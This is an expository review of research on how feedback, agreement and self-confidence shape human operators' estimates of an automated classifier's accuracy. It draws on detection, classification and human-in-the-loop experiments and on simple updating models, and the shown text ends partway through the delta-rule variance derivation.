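# Practice feedback and operators' beliefs about an automated classifier's accuracy

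## The task, the kinds of feedback and the belief being measured

An automated classifier assigns each case to a category, such as "target present" or "target absent". Many researchers call it an automated aid, because in most settings a person, the operator, still makes the final decision. Few classifiers are perfect, so to use one sensibly, an operator needs some idea of how often it errs. Chen et al. (2016) note that the reliability people perceive usually differs from the actual figure. The obvious remedy is practice with feedback, in which the operator works through cases whose correct answers are known and learns how the classifier did. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the feedback contains, and also on what researchers measure afterwards.

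### One trial

Much of the early evidence comes from a task that Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Framework of Automation Use*. For about three quarters of a second, the operator sees a photograph of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, that may contain a soldier in camouflage. The operator answers "present" or "absent" and rates his or her confidence on a five-point scale. The classifier's answer appears only after that, as the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Operators learn beforehand that a computer routine scans each photograph for contrasts that suggest a human being, and that it is not always right. A session has about 200 slides, about half of which contain a soldier. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments on a visual detection task of this kind, with nearly 275 university students.

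Suppose the operator answers "absent" and the classifier answers "present". There are only two categories, so exactly one answer is wrong, but the operator cannot tell which unless the experimenter reveals the true state, that is, whether the slide held a soldier. When the two agree, the operator still cannot tell whether they are right without knowing the true state, since both may have made the same mistake.

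In another version of the task, the classifier answers before the operator does. When operators answer first, their answers provide a record of unaided performance that they or the experimenter can compare with the classifier's record. This version provides no such record, because operators have already seen the classifier's answer when they give their own.

### Error rate, misses and false alarms

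The error rate is the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong. Accuracy, which many papers call reliability, is one minus the error rate. An error is either a miss, where the classifier fails to report a target that is there, or a false alarm, where it reports a target when there is none. The table gives invented results for two classifiers on the same 200 slides, 100 with a soldier and 100 without.

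| | Soldier there, answer "present" | Soldier there, answer "absent" (miss) | No soldier, answer "absent" | No soldier, answer "present" (false alarm) | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 85 | 15 | 95 | 5 | 20 | 90% |
| Classifier B | 95 | 5 | 85 | 15 | 20 | 90% |

Both classifiers have an error rate of 10%, but operators should treat their answers differently. When classifier A answers "present", it is right in 85 of 90 cases (94%). When it answers "absent", it is right in 95 of 110 (86%). For classifier B, the two percentages are reversed. An operator who knows only that the accuracy is 90% has a correct belief but does not know how much to trust a particular answer.

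The difference can arise from a single setting, the alert threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a paper on alerts for aircraft conflicts, distinguishes a system's sensitivity, which is how well it tells events from non-events, from its threshold, which is how much evidence it requires before alerting. The threshold determines the ratio of misses to false alarms. A contrast detector with a low threshold would report a soldier at the slightest contrast, so it would miss few soldiers but raise many false alarms. Experimenters can therefore vary the amount and the kind of error separately. One experiment, reanalyzed in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, combined starting accuracies of 75% and 90% with errors that were either misses or false alarms.

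Operators respond to the kind of error an aid makes, though not necessarily in their trust ratings. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues gave 68 people a collision-avoidance aid for simulated drones that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Where the two kinds of error were equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts, but behavior differed. People complied with alerts more often when the aid was miss-prone, which makes sense because such an aid seldom gives false alarms, and they relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms. (Research on alarms uses "reliance" in this narrow sense. Elsewhere it covers any use of the classifier's answer, which is the meaning needed for most feedback experiments.) *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* also found that trust did not differ between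 a low and a high rate of false alarms, using a target-recognition system whose sensitivity and reliability stayed constant.

### When feedback comes and what it contains

Feedback can come after every trial, as a running total during practice, or as a final total afterward. After trial 40 of the soldier task, a running total might read "classifier: 6 errors so far". Dzindolet and coworkers used final totals in their earlier studies, where some operators learned after all 200 slides how many errors they and the classifier had made. In a later experiment, the researchers gave feedback after each trial, at the end, or both.

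Feedback may tell the operator the true state, whether the classifier was right, whether the operator was right, or some combination of these. In a task with two categories, one of these often implies another. An operator who answered "absent" and reads "you were wrong" can work out that a soldier was there, and if the classifier's answer is also on the screen, the operator can tell whether that was right too. With six categories, "you were wrong" still leaves five possible answers, and the classifier's may or may not be the right one.

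Operators can use feedback to judge the classifier's accuracy only if they can see its answers. If they were shown the true state of 200 slides but not the classifier's answers, they could learn about their own accuracy but not the classifier's. Readers can easily overlook this condition when a paper reports only that participants "received feedback". In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), Holland and Neyedli met it. Their participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue, and saw an automated assistant's recommendation before answering. After each trial they learned whether they had been right and what the true answer was. This was enough to work out whether the assistant had been right, but participants had to do that themselves and keep count over 300 trials.

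With a total, the operator doesn't have to count errors but loses the detail about them. "The classifier made 20 errors" describes classifier A and classifier B equally well, and it doesn't show which slides the errors were on. A more detailed total could list misses and false alarms separately.

Operators can also learn the accuracy figure by being told it before they start, without any practice. Chen et al. call this learning by description, as opposed to experience, and note that studies of human decision-making have repeatedly found systematic differences between the two. A final total falls between them, because it describes cases the operator has just worked through.

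### Estimated accuracy, rated trust and reliance

Researchers have measured the effect of feedback in three main ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

Estimated accuracy is the operator's judgment of how often the classifier is right. A researcher can ask for a percentage or for the number of errors the operator expects in 200 trials, where an answer of 20 means an estimated accuracy of 90%. Of the three measures, only this one can be compared with the classifier's actual accuracy on the same scale, so it is the most direct test of whether a belief is true.

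Rated trust is an attitude, usually measured by asking how far operators agree with a statement. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants estimated a system's accuracy in percent over three rounds of a task, and separately rated three statements about trust on a seven-point scale. (The feedback in that title is input that users give to the system, not information that they get about it.) No particular point on a seven-point trust scale is correct for a classifier that is 90% accurate. Some researchers use a comparative rating instead. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people who compared photographs of faces rated both their trust in a face recognition system and their confidence in their own ability from 0 to 10. Relative trust is the trust rating minus the confidence rating.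 A score of +2 means that the person trusts the system more than their own ability, but it does not measure the error rate they expect.

Reliance is the behavior of using the classifier's answer. Researchers can measure it by counting how often operators switch to the classifier's answer on trials where the two at first disagree. They can also make operators choose between their own answers and the classifier's. At the end of the soldier task, students had to choose which set of answers would count on ten randomly selected trials, with each correct decision earning $0.50 in cafeteria coupons. A paper's title doesn't reliably show which outcome it reports. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) mainly measures whether participants follow the assistant's advice. Its two experiments differ only in whether participants get feedback after each conversation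 with the assistant.

Belief can influence trust, and trust can influence reliance, but neither fully determines the next. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009) tested whether trust links soldiers' belief in an identification aid to their reliance on it. Lee and See (2004), in their influential review *Trust in Automation*, concluded that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. For example, an operator may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative.

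*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) gives an example of reliance changing without a detectable change in reported trust. The experiment used the orange and blue images but gave participants no feedback. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten trials, participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". Average trust did not change detectably in either group, but the rate at which people switched to the aid's answer drifted slightly upward in the group with the improving aid and slightly downward in the other. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. The experiment is therefore better evidence that behavior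 can change without a detectable change in trust ratings than that people follow accuracy closely.

### Measuring the error in an estimate

Calibration is how closely estimated accuracy matches actual accuracy. The simplest measure is the signed error:

signed error = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

If a classifier is right 90% of the time and an operator estimates 80%, the signed error is −10 percentage points, an underestimate. The absolute error ignores the sign, so it is 10 points.

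The mean signed error and the mean absolute error can give opposite impressions of a group. Suppose four operators estimate this classifier's accuracy at 100%, 98%, 82% and 80%. Their average equals the true accuracy of 90%, so the mean signed error is zero and the group looks perfectly calibrated. But each operator is off by at least 8 points, and the mean absolute error is 9 points. Now suppose feedback moves the estimates to 92%, 91%, 89% and 88%, which still average 90%. Someone who saw only the group averages would conclude that feedback had no effect, even though it cut the mean absolute error from 9 points to 1.5. The signed error is still useful because it shows whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate the classifier, but it doesn't show how far off individuals are.

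Calibration also differs from the ability to tell a better classifier from a worse one. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) evaluates estimates on both, and calls the second sensitivity. An operator who estimates 70% for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time, gets the difference between them right, but both estimates are 10 points too low.

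### Using a classifier too little or too much

Disuse is relying on a classifier too little, and misuse is relying on it too much. Dzindolet and colleagues define both terms by results. In their account, a rational operator relies on the classifier when that brings the most gain or the least loss, and ignores it otherwise. Other researchers judge each case separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

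The two standards can conflict. If an operator is right on 80% of slides alone and can't tell when a classifier that is right on 90% has erred, the operator does best by accepting all of the classifier's answers. That means accepting 20 wrong answers in 200, each of which counts as over-reliance when judged case by case. Dzindolet and colleagues use both standards, and in one analysis they measure misuse as the probability that the operator errs when the classifier has erred.

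In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce distinguish several reasons why operators choose the worse option. Sometimes operators do not realize that they have a choice. Sometimes they make an appraisal error, which in the soldier task means misjudging whether they or the classifier are more likely to succeed. Sometimes they know which option is better and choose the other. Beck and colleagues call this an action error, but Cornelius (2025) uses the later name, intent error, in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, a thesis on simulated firing decisions.

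An appraisal error depends on how the operator ranks the classifier against himself or herself, so it differs from a poor estimate of the classifier's accuracy. Suppose again that the classifier is right 90% of the time and the operator 80%. One operator puts the classifier at 82% and himself at 78%. His estimate of the classifier is 8 points too low, but he still ranks the two correctly. Another puts the classifier at 88% and herself at 92%. Her estimate of the classifier is only 2 points too low, but she makes an appraisal error because she overestimates her own accuracy. Feedback on the classifier alone would do little to correct this. Feedback about accuracy would help even less with an intent error, because an operator who makes one already knows which option is better.

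## Why operators misjudge a classifier when they get no feedback

Outside the laboratory, operators often work without feedback. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give several reasons. Developers may not tell users how accurate a model is. The outcome may arrive only much later, as with a long-term investment. Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. For example, a college that rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have done. Operators still form beliefs about the classifier's accuracy. They start with expectations, then draw conclusions from what they can see, mainly whether the classifier's answers match their own.

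### Expectations before use

People tend to expect few errors from a machine. In 2002 work on the visual detection task, Dzindolet and colleagues told people that their aid was imperfect and asked how many errors it would make in 200 trials. The average prediction was 14.19 errors for an automated aid and 46.17 for a human one, or accuracies of about 93% and 77%. Nobody had yet seen either aid at work, so the gap reflects what people already believed about machines and other people.

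Researchers often explain the gap with a "perfect automation" schema, a ready-made set of beliefs, applied to each new case, that machines perform at or near perfection. A machine's error contradicts the schema, so people notice and remember it, whereas they expect errors from a human aid. People should therefore start with too high an opinion of the machine and then lower it too far. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and report that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because of this schema.

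An explanation that covers both overestimates and underestimates is hard to refute unless someone measures the schema. For years, researchers supposed that people with a strong schema lose more trust after an error, but they had no independent way to identify those people. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* introduced a questionnaire with separate scales for high expectations and all-or-none thinking, and tried it in two studies in which people used imperfect aids and reported their trust. Separate scales are useful because the two beliefs need not go together. Someone might expect 14 errors in 200 trials and take each of them calmly, while someone else might conclude from a single error that the machine doesn't work. High expectations explain the optimistic predictions, but something like all-or-none thinking is needed to explain why an estimate would then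 fall below the truth.

People predicted 14 errors, so they did not expect perfection, as a literal reading of the schema would require, although they had been told in advance that the aid would err. An experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, described by Zhang and colleagues, raises a more serious difficulty for the schema. Participants did a simulated warehouse management task with automation that was right 75% of the time. The experimenters told some participants that its reliability was 60%, others 75% and others 90%. Those told 90% later gave more accurate estimates of its reliability than the other two groups, who underestimated it. If high expectations make errors more damaging, the 90% group should have given the lowest estimates.

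A simpler account fits this pattern, in which people average the figure they have heard with their own impression. To use invented numbers, if that impression were about 60%, those who heard 60% would estimate 60%, those who heard 75% would estimate 67.5%, and those who heard 90% would estimate 75%, which is correct. On this account, the 90% group's optimism did no harm and cancelled part of another error. A figure from an experimenter differs from a long-held belief about machines, so the result doesn't rule out the schema. Another experiment in the same review, by Pop and colleagues, gives the schema some support. In a simulated X-ray task, people with high expectations of automation adjusted their estimates more when its reliability changed. But the changes included improvements as well as declines, and the schema predicts a special sensitivity to errors.

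The averaging account does not explain why people's own impressions should be too low. One possible explanation does not require them to hold any beliefs about machines.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Suppose an operator answers first, then sees the classifier's answer, and never learns the true state. The operator can still see whether the two answers agree, and may be tempted to assume their own answers are correct and count every disagreement as an error by the classifier.

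Let *h* be the operator's accuracy when working alone and *a* the classifier's accuracy. With two categories, the answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Assume that the errors are independent, so that the classifier is no more likely to err on the cases the operator gets wrong than on any others. Both are then right with probability *ha* and both wrong with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*), which gives:

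agreement = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

If an operator is right on 70% of cases and a classifier on 90%, both are right on 63% and both are wrong on 3%, so they agree on 66%. The operator sees a disagreement on the other 34% and concludes that the classifier errs on 34% of cases, when it errs on 10%. In 100 cases, 27 of the 34 disagreements are the operator's mistakes and 7 are the classifier's. The operator doesn't notice the classifier's other 3 errors because they both made the same mistake.

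Subtracting *a* from both sides shows how far off the shortcut is:

agreement − *a* = (1 − *h*)(1 − 2*a*)

The right-hand side is negative whenever the operator is fallible and the classifier is right more than half the time. A fallible operator who uses the shortcut therefore underestimates the accuracy of every useful classifier, and less skilled operators underestimate it more. The table gives the accuracy an operator would infer.

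| Operator's own accuracy | Classifier right on 70% | Classifier right on 90% | Classifier right on 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 66% | 70% |
| 80% | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 82% | 90% |

If operators judge a classifier by how often it agrees with them, even a flawless one looks no more accurate than they are. Judging by agreement also makes the differences between classifiers look smaller. For an operator who is right on 70% of cases, an improvement in the classifier from 70% to 90% accuracy raises agreement by only 8 points. This may be part of the reason reported trust barely changed in the orange-and-blue experiment when the aid's accuracy changed and participants got no feedback.

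In 2002, people predicted 14 errors from a machine and 46 from a human aid. Over 200 trials, an operator with 70% accuracy would disagree about 68 times with a classifier that is right on 90%. Someone who expected 14 errors from the machine would be badly disappointed, much more so than someone who expected 46 from an equally accurate human aid. Operators' opinion of a machine could therefore fall further than their opinion of a person, even if they judged both by the same rule and without all-or-none thinking.

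Operators can also overestimate a classifier's accuracy. In the version of the task where the classifier answers first, an operator may adopt its answer much of the time, which leaves almost no way to tell a good classifier from a poor one. Suppose the operator copies the answer on 80% of trials and judges independently, with 70% accuracy, on the rest. If the classifier is right on 90% of cases, agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.932, or about 93%, which is close to the classifier's accuracy only by luck. If the classifier is right on only 60% of cases, agreement is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.908, or about 91%, and an operator who uses agreement to estimate accuracy will be 31 points too high.

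All of this is an illustration of what one rule would produce. Real operators may not keep count, and they may give some disagreements more weight than others. Nor are errors usually independent. The same things can mislead a person and a machine, such as a bush shaped like a crouching soldier. Let *w* be the share of cases that both get wrong. The share that both get right is then *h* + *a* − 1 + *w*, and the total is:

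agreement = *h* + *a* − 1 + 2*w*

Suppose the operator is right 70% of the time and the classifier 90%. If their errors are independent, *w*, the share of cases both get wrong, is 0.03, and they agree on 66% of cases. If they never err on the same case, *w* is zero and agreement drops to 60%. If the operator shares all of the classifier's errors, *w* is 0.10 and agreement rises to 80%. The classifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but it looks more accurate to the operator when more of its errors coincide with the operator's.

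Shared errors can even make a less accurate classifier look better than a more accurate one. If an operator is right on 70% of cases, a classifier that makes exactly the same mistakes would always agree with the operator and so look perfect, while a classifier with 90% accuracy would agree on at most 80% of cases. Yet an operator has least to gain from a classifier that repeats his or her own mistakes. Lu and Yin similarly note that people who are unaware of their biases may rely too much on models that share them and too little on models that would compensate for them.

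### Do people use agreement this way?

Lu and Yin tested the idea directly by holding a model's accuracy fixed and varying only how often it agreed with people. The 301 participants, recruited online, read profiles from real speed-dating events and predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again. In each case, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer, and they received no feedback at any point.

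The first 20 cases came from a pilot study, where people had felt confident about them and at least 80% had given the same answer. The majority answer was right on 14 of the 20. Each of three models was also right on 14, but one matched the majority answer on 40% of the cases, one on 70% and one on 100%. These models cover the range that the last formula allows when both accuracies are 0.7, from 40% agreement if the model and the majority never err together to 100% if they always do.

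The manipulation worked reasonably well on individuals, whose first answers matched those of the three models on 45%, 67% and 90% of cases. Participants who had seen more agreement gave higher estimates of the model's accuracy and rated it as more competent and more reliable, although all three models were 70% accurate. Because participants estimated accuracy as well as rating their trust, this is the most direct evidence available that agreement affects how accurate people believe a model is.

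Agreement also affected reliance, though less strongly. All three models gave identical predictions on ten further cases that people found difficult. When participants at first disagreed with the model, those from the high-agreement group switched to its answer more often than those from the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. This happened both where the model was right and where it was wrong, so agreement did not help people decide when to follow it. In another experiment, with 466 people, agreement no longer had a significant effect on reliance once the researchers had revealed the model's overall accuracy.

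*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found much less. Homophily is the tendency to favor those who resemble oneself. The study's 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. In the first 15 cases, the researchers made the algorithm agree with each participant on 9, 5 or 1 of the 10 hardest by switching between two real models, each about 66% accurate, that gave different predictions on those cases. Some participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested, and others did not. Everyone then judged 15 more cases without feedback.

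Agreement in the first phase had no detectable effect on how often people's answers matched the algorithm's in the second. Among people without feedback, moving from low to medium agreement raised the rate of switching by 9 percentage points, but this increase was not quite significant even on a lenient one-sided test. It was significant in an analysis of only the difficult cases. But high agreement did not produce the most reliance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may ignore an algorithm that always agrees with them because it seems redundant, and one that rarely agrees because it seems unreliable.

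The two experiments differ in ways that reduce the conflict between their results. Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt confident, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard cases, where participants' predictions were right only 45% of the time. An operator who is guessing learns nothing about the classifier from agreement, because when *h* is 0.5 the formula for independent errors gives 50% agreement whatever the classifier's accuracy. Participants who gave agreement little weight on such cases were being sensible. They also saw the algorithm's numerical probabilities and had heard that these were well calibrated, so they had other grounds for judging it. Fogliato and colleagues measured reliance, perceived usefulness and confidence, but not estimated accuracy, so their experiment weakens the claim that agreement drives people's use of a classifier more than the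 claim that agreement affects their beliefs about it.

### Why obvious mistakes weigh heavily

Without feedback, operators can confidently identify a classifier's errors mostly on easy cases, and these errors may be an unrepresentative sample. When a slide shows a soldier standing in the open and the classifier reports "absent", the operator is nearly certain that the classifier is wrong. When they disagree about a slide full of dense brush, either the operator or the classifier could be wrong.

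Two hypothetical classifiers, C and D, each make 20 errors on a set of 100 easy slides and 100 hard ones. C makes all its errors on hard slides, while D makes 10 on easy slides and 10 on hard ones. An operator who is certain of the answers only on the easy slides sees no definite errors by C and 10 by D, although both are right 90% of the time.

The operator may then infer that a classifier that misses an obvious soldier must do even worse when the soldier is well hidden. This inference is sound for a human colleague, because people tend to find the same slides hard, but it can fail for a machine. A contrast detector might overlook a soldier in plain view whose uniform matches the brightness of the ground, yet find one behind branches that most people would miss.

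Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, examined this inference with a target-detection task. In their first study, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In their second, the aid erred only on difficult trials for one group. For two other groups it also erred on easy trials, missing targets for one group and giving false alarms for the other. In both studies, people whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Misses and false alarms had similar effects. Neither trust nor disagreement measures how many errors people thought the aid had made. But the effect of easy errors on how people treated the aid in difficult trials is what one would expect if operators take an obvious mistake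 as evidence about the aid's general ability. Zhang and colleagues draw the same lesson from this line of research, and attribute the effect to how noticeable such failures are.

In a third experiment, Lu and Yin separately varied how confident people felt on the cases where they agreed with the model and on the cases where they disagreed with it. Confident disagreement reduced people's reliance on the model when they had agreed with it mainly on cases they felt sure about, but made no difference when they had agreed mostly on cases they felt unsure about. So the effect of an apparently obvious mistake depends on what else the operator has seen the model do.

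### Overestimating one's own skill

An operator could in principle correct for the weakness of the agreement shortcut. Someone who knows his or her own accuracy can solve the agreement formula for the classifier's, assuming independent errors:

*a* = (agreement − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1)

With agreement of 66% and a true *h* of 0.7, this gives 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9, which is correct. But without feedback, operators don't know *h* either, and misjudging it distorts their estimate of the classifier's accuracy. An operator who is right on 70% of cases but believes the figure is 80% would put the classifier's accuracy at about 77%. One who believes it is 90% would estimate 70%, and one who believes he is always right would estimate 66%.

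Ten points of overconfidence are thus enough to cause an appraisal error. An operator who believes they are 80% accurate and the classifier is 77% accurate ranks the two in the wrong order, since the classifier is actually 20 points more accurate. Operators can make this error without any special distrust of machines or any mistake in arithmetic.

According to the literature that Zhang and colleagues review, people often overestimate their own competence, especially when a task looks easy. In one of the reviewed studies, Kantowitz and colleagues found that people were more likely to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the system, particularly in familiar settings. In another, De Vries and colleagues found that the difference between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people handed over control, and that people had a basic bias toward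 trusting their own abilities. These results show that self-assessment matters to the use of automation, but they concern trust and choice, so they don't show how much it lowers people's estimates of a system's accuracy.

The rearrest experiment shows how poorly confidence can track skill. The participants of Fogliato and colleagues were right on 73% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones, yet their average confidence dropped only from 3.9 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. One cannot convert points on that scale into percentages, but a small fall in confidence accompanied a fall to below chance. The cases that Lu and Yin selected make a similar point, since the majority was confidently wrong on 6 of 20. (The researchers chose those cases deliberately, so the proportion does not indicate how common such mistakes are.)

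In the rearrest experiment, people without feedback also became more confident in their own predictive ability after more agreement with the algorithm. Their confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale from low to medium agreement and by a further 0.17 from medium to high, though the second increase was less certain statistically. No such effect appeared among people who learned the outcomes. If operators take agreement as proof that they are right, they may be quicker to blame the classifier when it later disagrees with them, but this is an inference, because the experiment did not measure whom people blamed.

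### When users correct the classifier

The operators discussed so far did not know the right answers. In a group of image recognition experiments, people did know them, but their estimates of the system's accuracy still depended on what they did with its errors. "Feedback" in these experiments means what users gave to the system, and nobody told them how it had performed.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 people viewed 90 images in three rounds of 30. A simulated system had drawn boxes around the human faces it had supposedly detected. It was wrong on 18 images, either missing a face or putting a box around something else. Participants could judge each result for themselves because almost anyone can see whether a picture contains a face. The researchers excluded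 the few participants who judged the results poorly.

All participants judged whether each result was right or wrong. In half of the conditions, they also had to correct the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. The system did not learn, and its accuracy followed a fixed schedule. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%, with the same total number of errors in each case.

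After each round, participants estimated the system's accuracy in percent. Those who made corrections gave lower estimates and reported less trust than those who did not, whether the system improved, deteriorated or stayed the same. The difference between the groups accounted for only a few percent of the variation in estimates (generalized eta squared = 0.035). Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that repairing an error takes time and attention, which makes it easier to remember than a result that needed only a click. If so, participants would have misjudged accuracy because of memory or attention, even though they knew which results were wrong. The design does not rule out another explanation. Participants who made corrections also believed that the system was learning from them, so they may have judged it by a stricter standard.

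The same three researchers separated these explanations in the first of three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (July 2026). The system was now 80% accurate in every round. Some of the 107 participants only marked results as right or wrong, while others also corrected them. Within each group, some believed the system was updating and others did not, but this belief made no detectable difference. Making corrections had a weaker effect than before and did not significantly change estimated accuracy (reported *p* = 0.050) or trust. The only significant difference was that people who made corrections thought the system had changed more for the worse over the three rounds. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both perceived accuracy and trust, but this fits the 2020 results better than the new ones.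 The experiment is also not an independent replication, because the researchers kept the original data for two of the four conditions and collected new data only for the other two.

In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. One group gave the system no feedback, a second corrected the category and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. Neither kind of feedback affected participants' estimates of the system's accuracy or their trust in it.

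Accuracy was 80% throughout, but people's estimates of it fell between the first and last rounds of the image task and rose over the rounds of both text experiments. The rise persisted in the last experiment, where the researchers showed the passages to different people in different orders. They propose that users think less of the system each time it misses a face, which is plainly a mistake, but may gradually come to accept its reasoning about which words are important, which is partly a matter of taste. No experiment varied subjectivity while keeping the task the same, and only the text system explained its decisions, so the explanations could have caused the difference instead.

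## How estimates change when the right answer follows each trial

When the right answer follows each trial, operators can see whether the classifier was right, so they no longer have to judge its accuracy by how often it agrees with them. They still have to estimate a percentage from a long series of right and wrong answers, usually from memory. They also have to decide how much weight to give old answers relative to recent ones, which matters if the classifier's accuracy can change.

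### Estimates after every case

In three experiments at the University of Western Australia, a total of 260 undergraduates estimated a classifier's accuracy after every case they worked on. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of these experiments, and the same researchers published the third separately.

Participants used a set of rules to sort vessels, shown as small white circles on a sea chart, into six categories, such as cargo vessel. The participant first classified the vessel and rated how likely that answer was to be right. The participant then saw the classifier's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. Feedback followed, giving the correct category and showing whether the participant and the classifier had been right. Finally, the participant used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate the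 probability that the classifier's next answer would be correct.

The feedback was about as complete as trial-level feedback can be, and the experiments measured estimated accuracy rather than rated trust. The classifier's errors were unrelated to the vessels' features, so participants could learn only its overall accuracy. Because every participant received feedback, the experiments show how people learn from it but not how their estimates compare with those of people who received none.

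The classifier's accuracy followed a fixed schedule, and nobody warned participants when it was about to change.

| Experiment | Group | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single change (120 cases) | High start | 90% for 40 cases, then 75% for 80 |
| | Low start | 60% for 40 cases, then 75% for 80 |
| Repeated switches (160 cases) | Constant | 75% throughout |
| | High start | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 cases each |
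| | Low start | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 cases each |
| Temporary drop (160 cases) | Small drop | 90% for 40 cases, 70% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| | Medium drop | 90% for 40 cases, 50% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
| | Large drop | 90% for 40 cases, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |

Participants heard an accuracy figure beforehand only in the experiment with a temporary drop, where the experimenters told them that the classifier had been right 90% of the time.

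On average, estimates moved toward the classifier's actual accuracy, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people who had experienced a period of low accuracy still gave lower estimates once the classifier was performing well again.

The classifier's most recent answer had a large effect on operators' next estimate of its accuracy. Psychologists call this a recency effect. Most earlier researchers had asked for estimates only after blocks of many cases, which made the effect hard to see.

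In these experiments, the recency effect moved people's estimates in the wrong direction. The experimenters fixed the number of errors in each block of eight or ten cases, so after an error the next answer was slightly more likely to be right. In a block with exactly one error, for example, the classifier was certain to be right on every case after that error. Yet people lowered their estimates after an error. They could not have known that the number was fixed, and with many real systems a recent failure may well mean that more are likely.

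People used the slider to estimate how likely the classifier's next answer was to be right, so someone who thought the classifier was temporarily making more errors could give a low figure without being wrong about its overall accuracy. The slider also returned to 50% before each estimate, which may have pulled answers toward the middle. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, this would look like underestimation.

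Hutchinson and colleagues also recorded whether participants accepted the classifier's recommendations. Participants were more likely to accept one when their estimate of the classifier's accuracy exceeded their confidence in their own answer. After a period of low accuracy, however, estimates and acceptance rates diverged.

### Averaging all experience, or favoring recent answers

If a classifier's accuracy never changes, the best an operator can do is to count every answer equally. A standard way to combine such a count with a prior belief is the beta-binomial model:

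estimate = (*p* + right answers) / (*p* + *q* + right answers + wrong answers)

Here *p* and *q* express the operator's prior belief as if it came from having already seen *p* right answers and *q* wrong ones. An operator who expects 90% accuracy, about as firmly as if they had seen ten cases, has *p* = 9 and *q* = 1. If the classifier is wrong on the first case, the estimate falls from 90% to 9/11, or about 82%. A later error matters far less. After 190 cases with 171 right answers, the estimate is again 90%, but one more error lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

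Under the delta rule, each answer keeps its power to move the estimate, however many cases came before it. After each case, the operator shifts the estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between what happened and what he or she expected:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. With *α* = 0.1, an error lowers an estimate of 90% to 0.9 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.81, or 81%, while a correct answer would raise it only to 91%. After the error, about six correct answers in a row bring the estimate back to 90%, and ten bring it to about 93%.

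The result is an average that gives more weight to recent cases. With a learning rate of 0.1, the latest answer has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. The last ten answers together account for 65% of the estimate. The learning rate also directly measures the recency effect, because it equals the difference between the estimate after a right answer and the estimate after a wrong one, which are 91% and 81% in the example.

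Under this rule, practice never brings the estimate to rest. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is fixed at *a* and its errors come at random. Each update shrinks the old deviation from *a* by a factor of 1 − *α* and adds fresh variation from the latest answer. In the long run the two effects balance, so the variance *V* of the estimate satisfies:

*V* = (1 − *α*)²*V* + *α*²*a*(1 − *a*)

*V* = *αa*(1 − *a*) / (2 − *α*)

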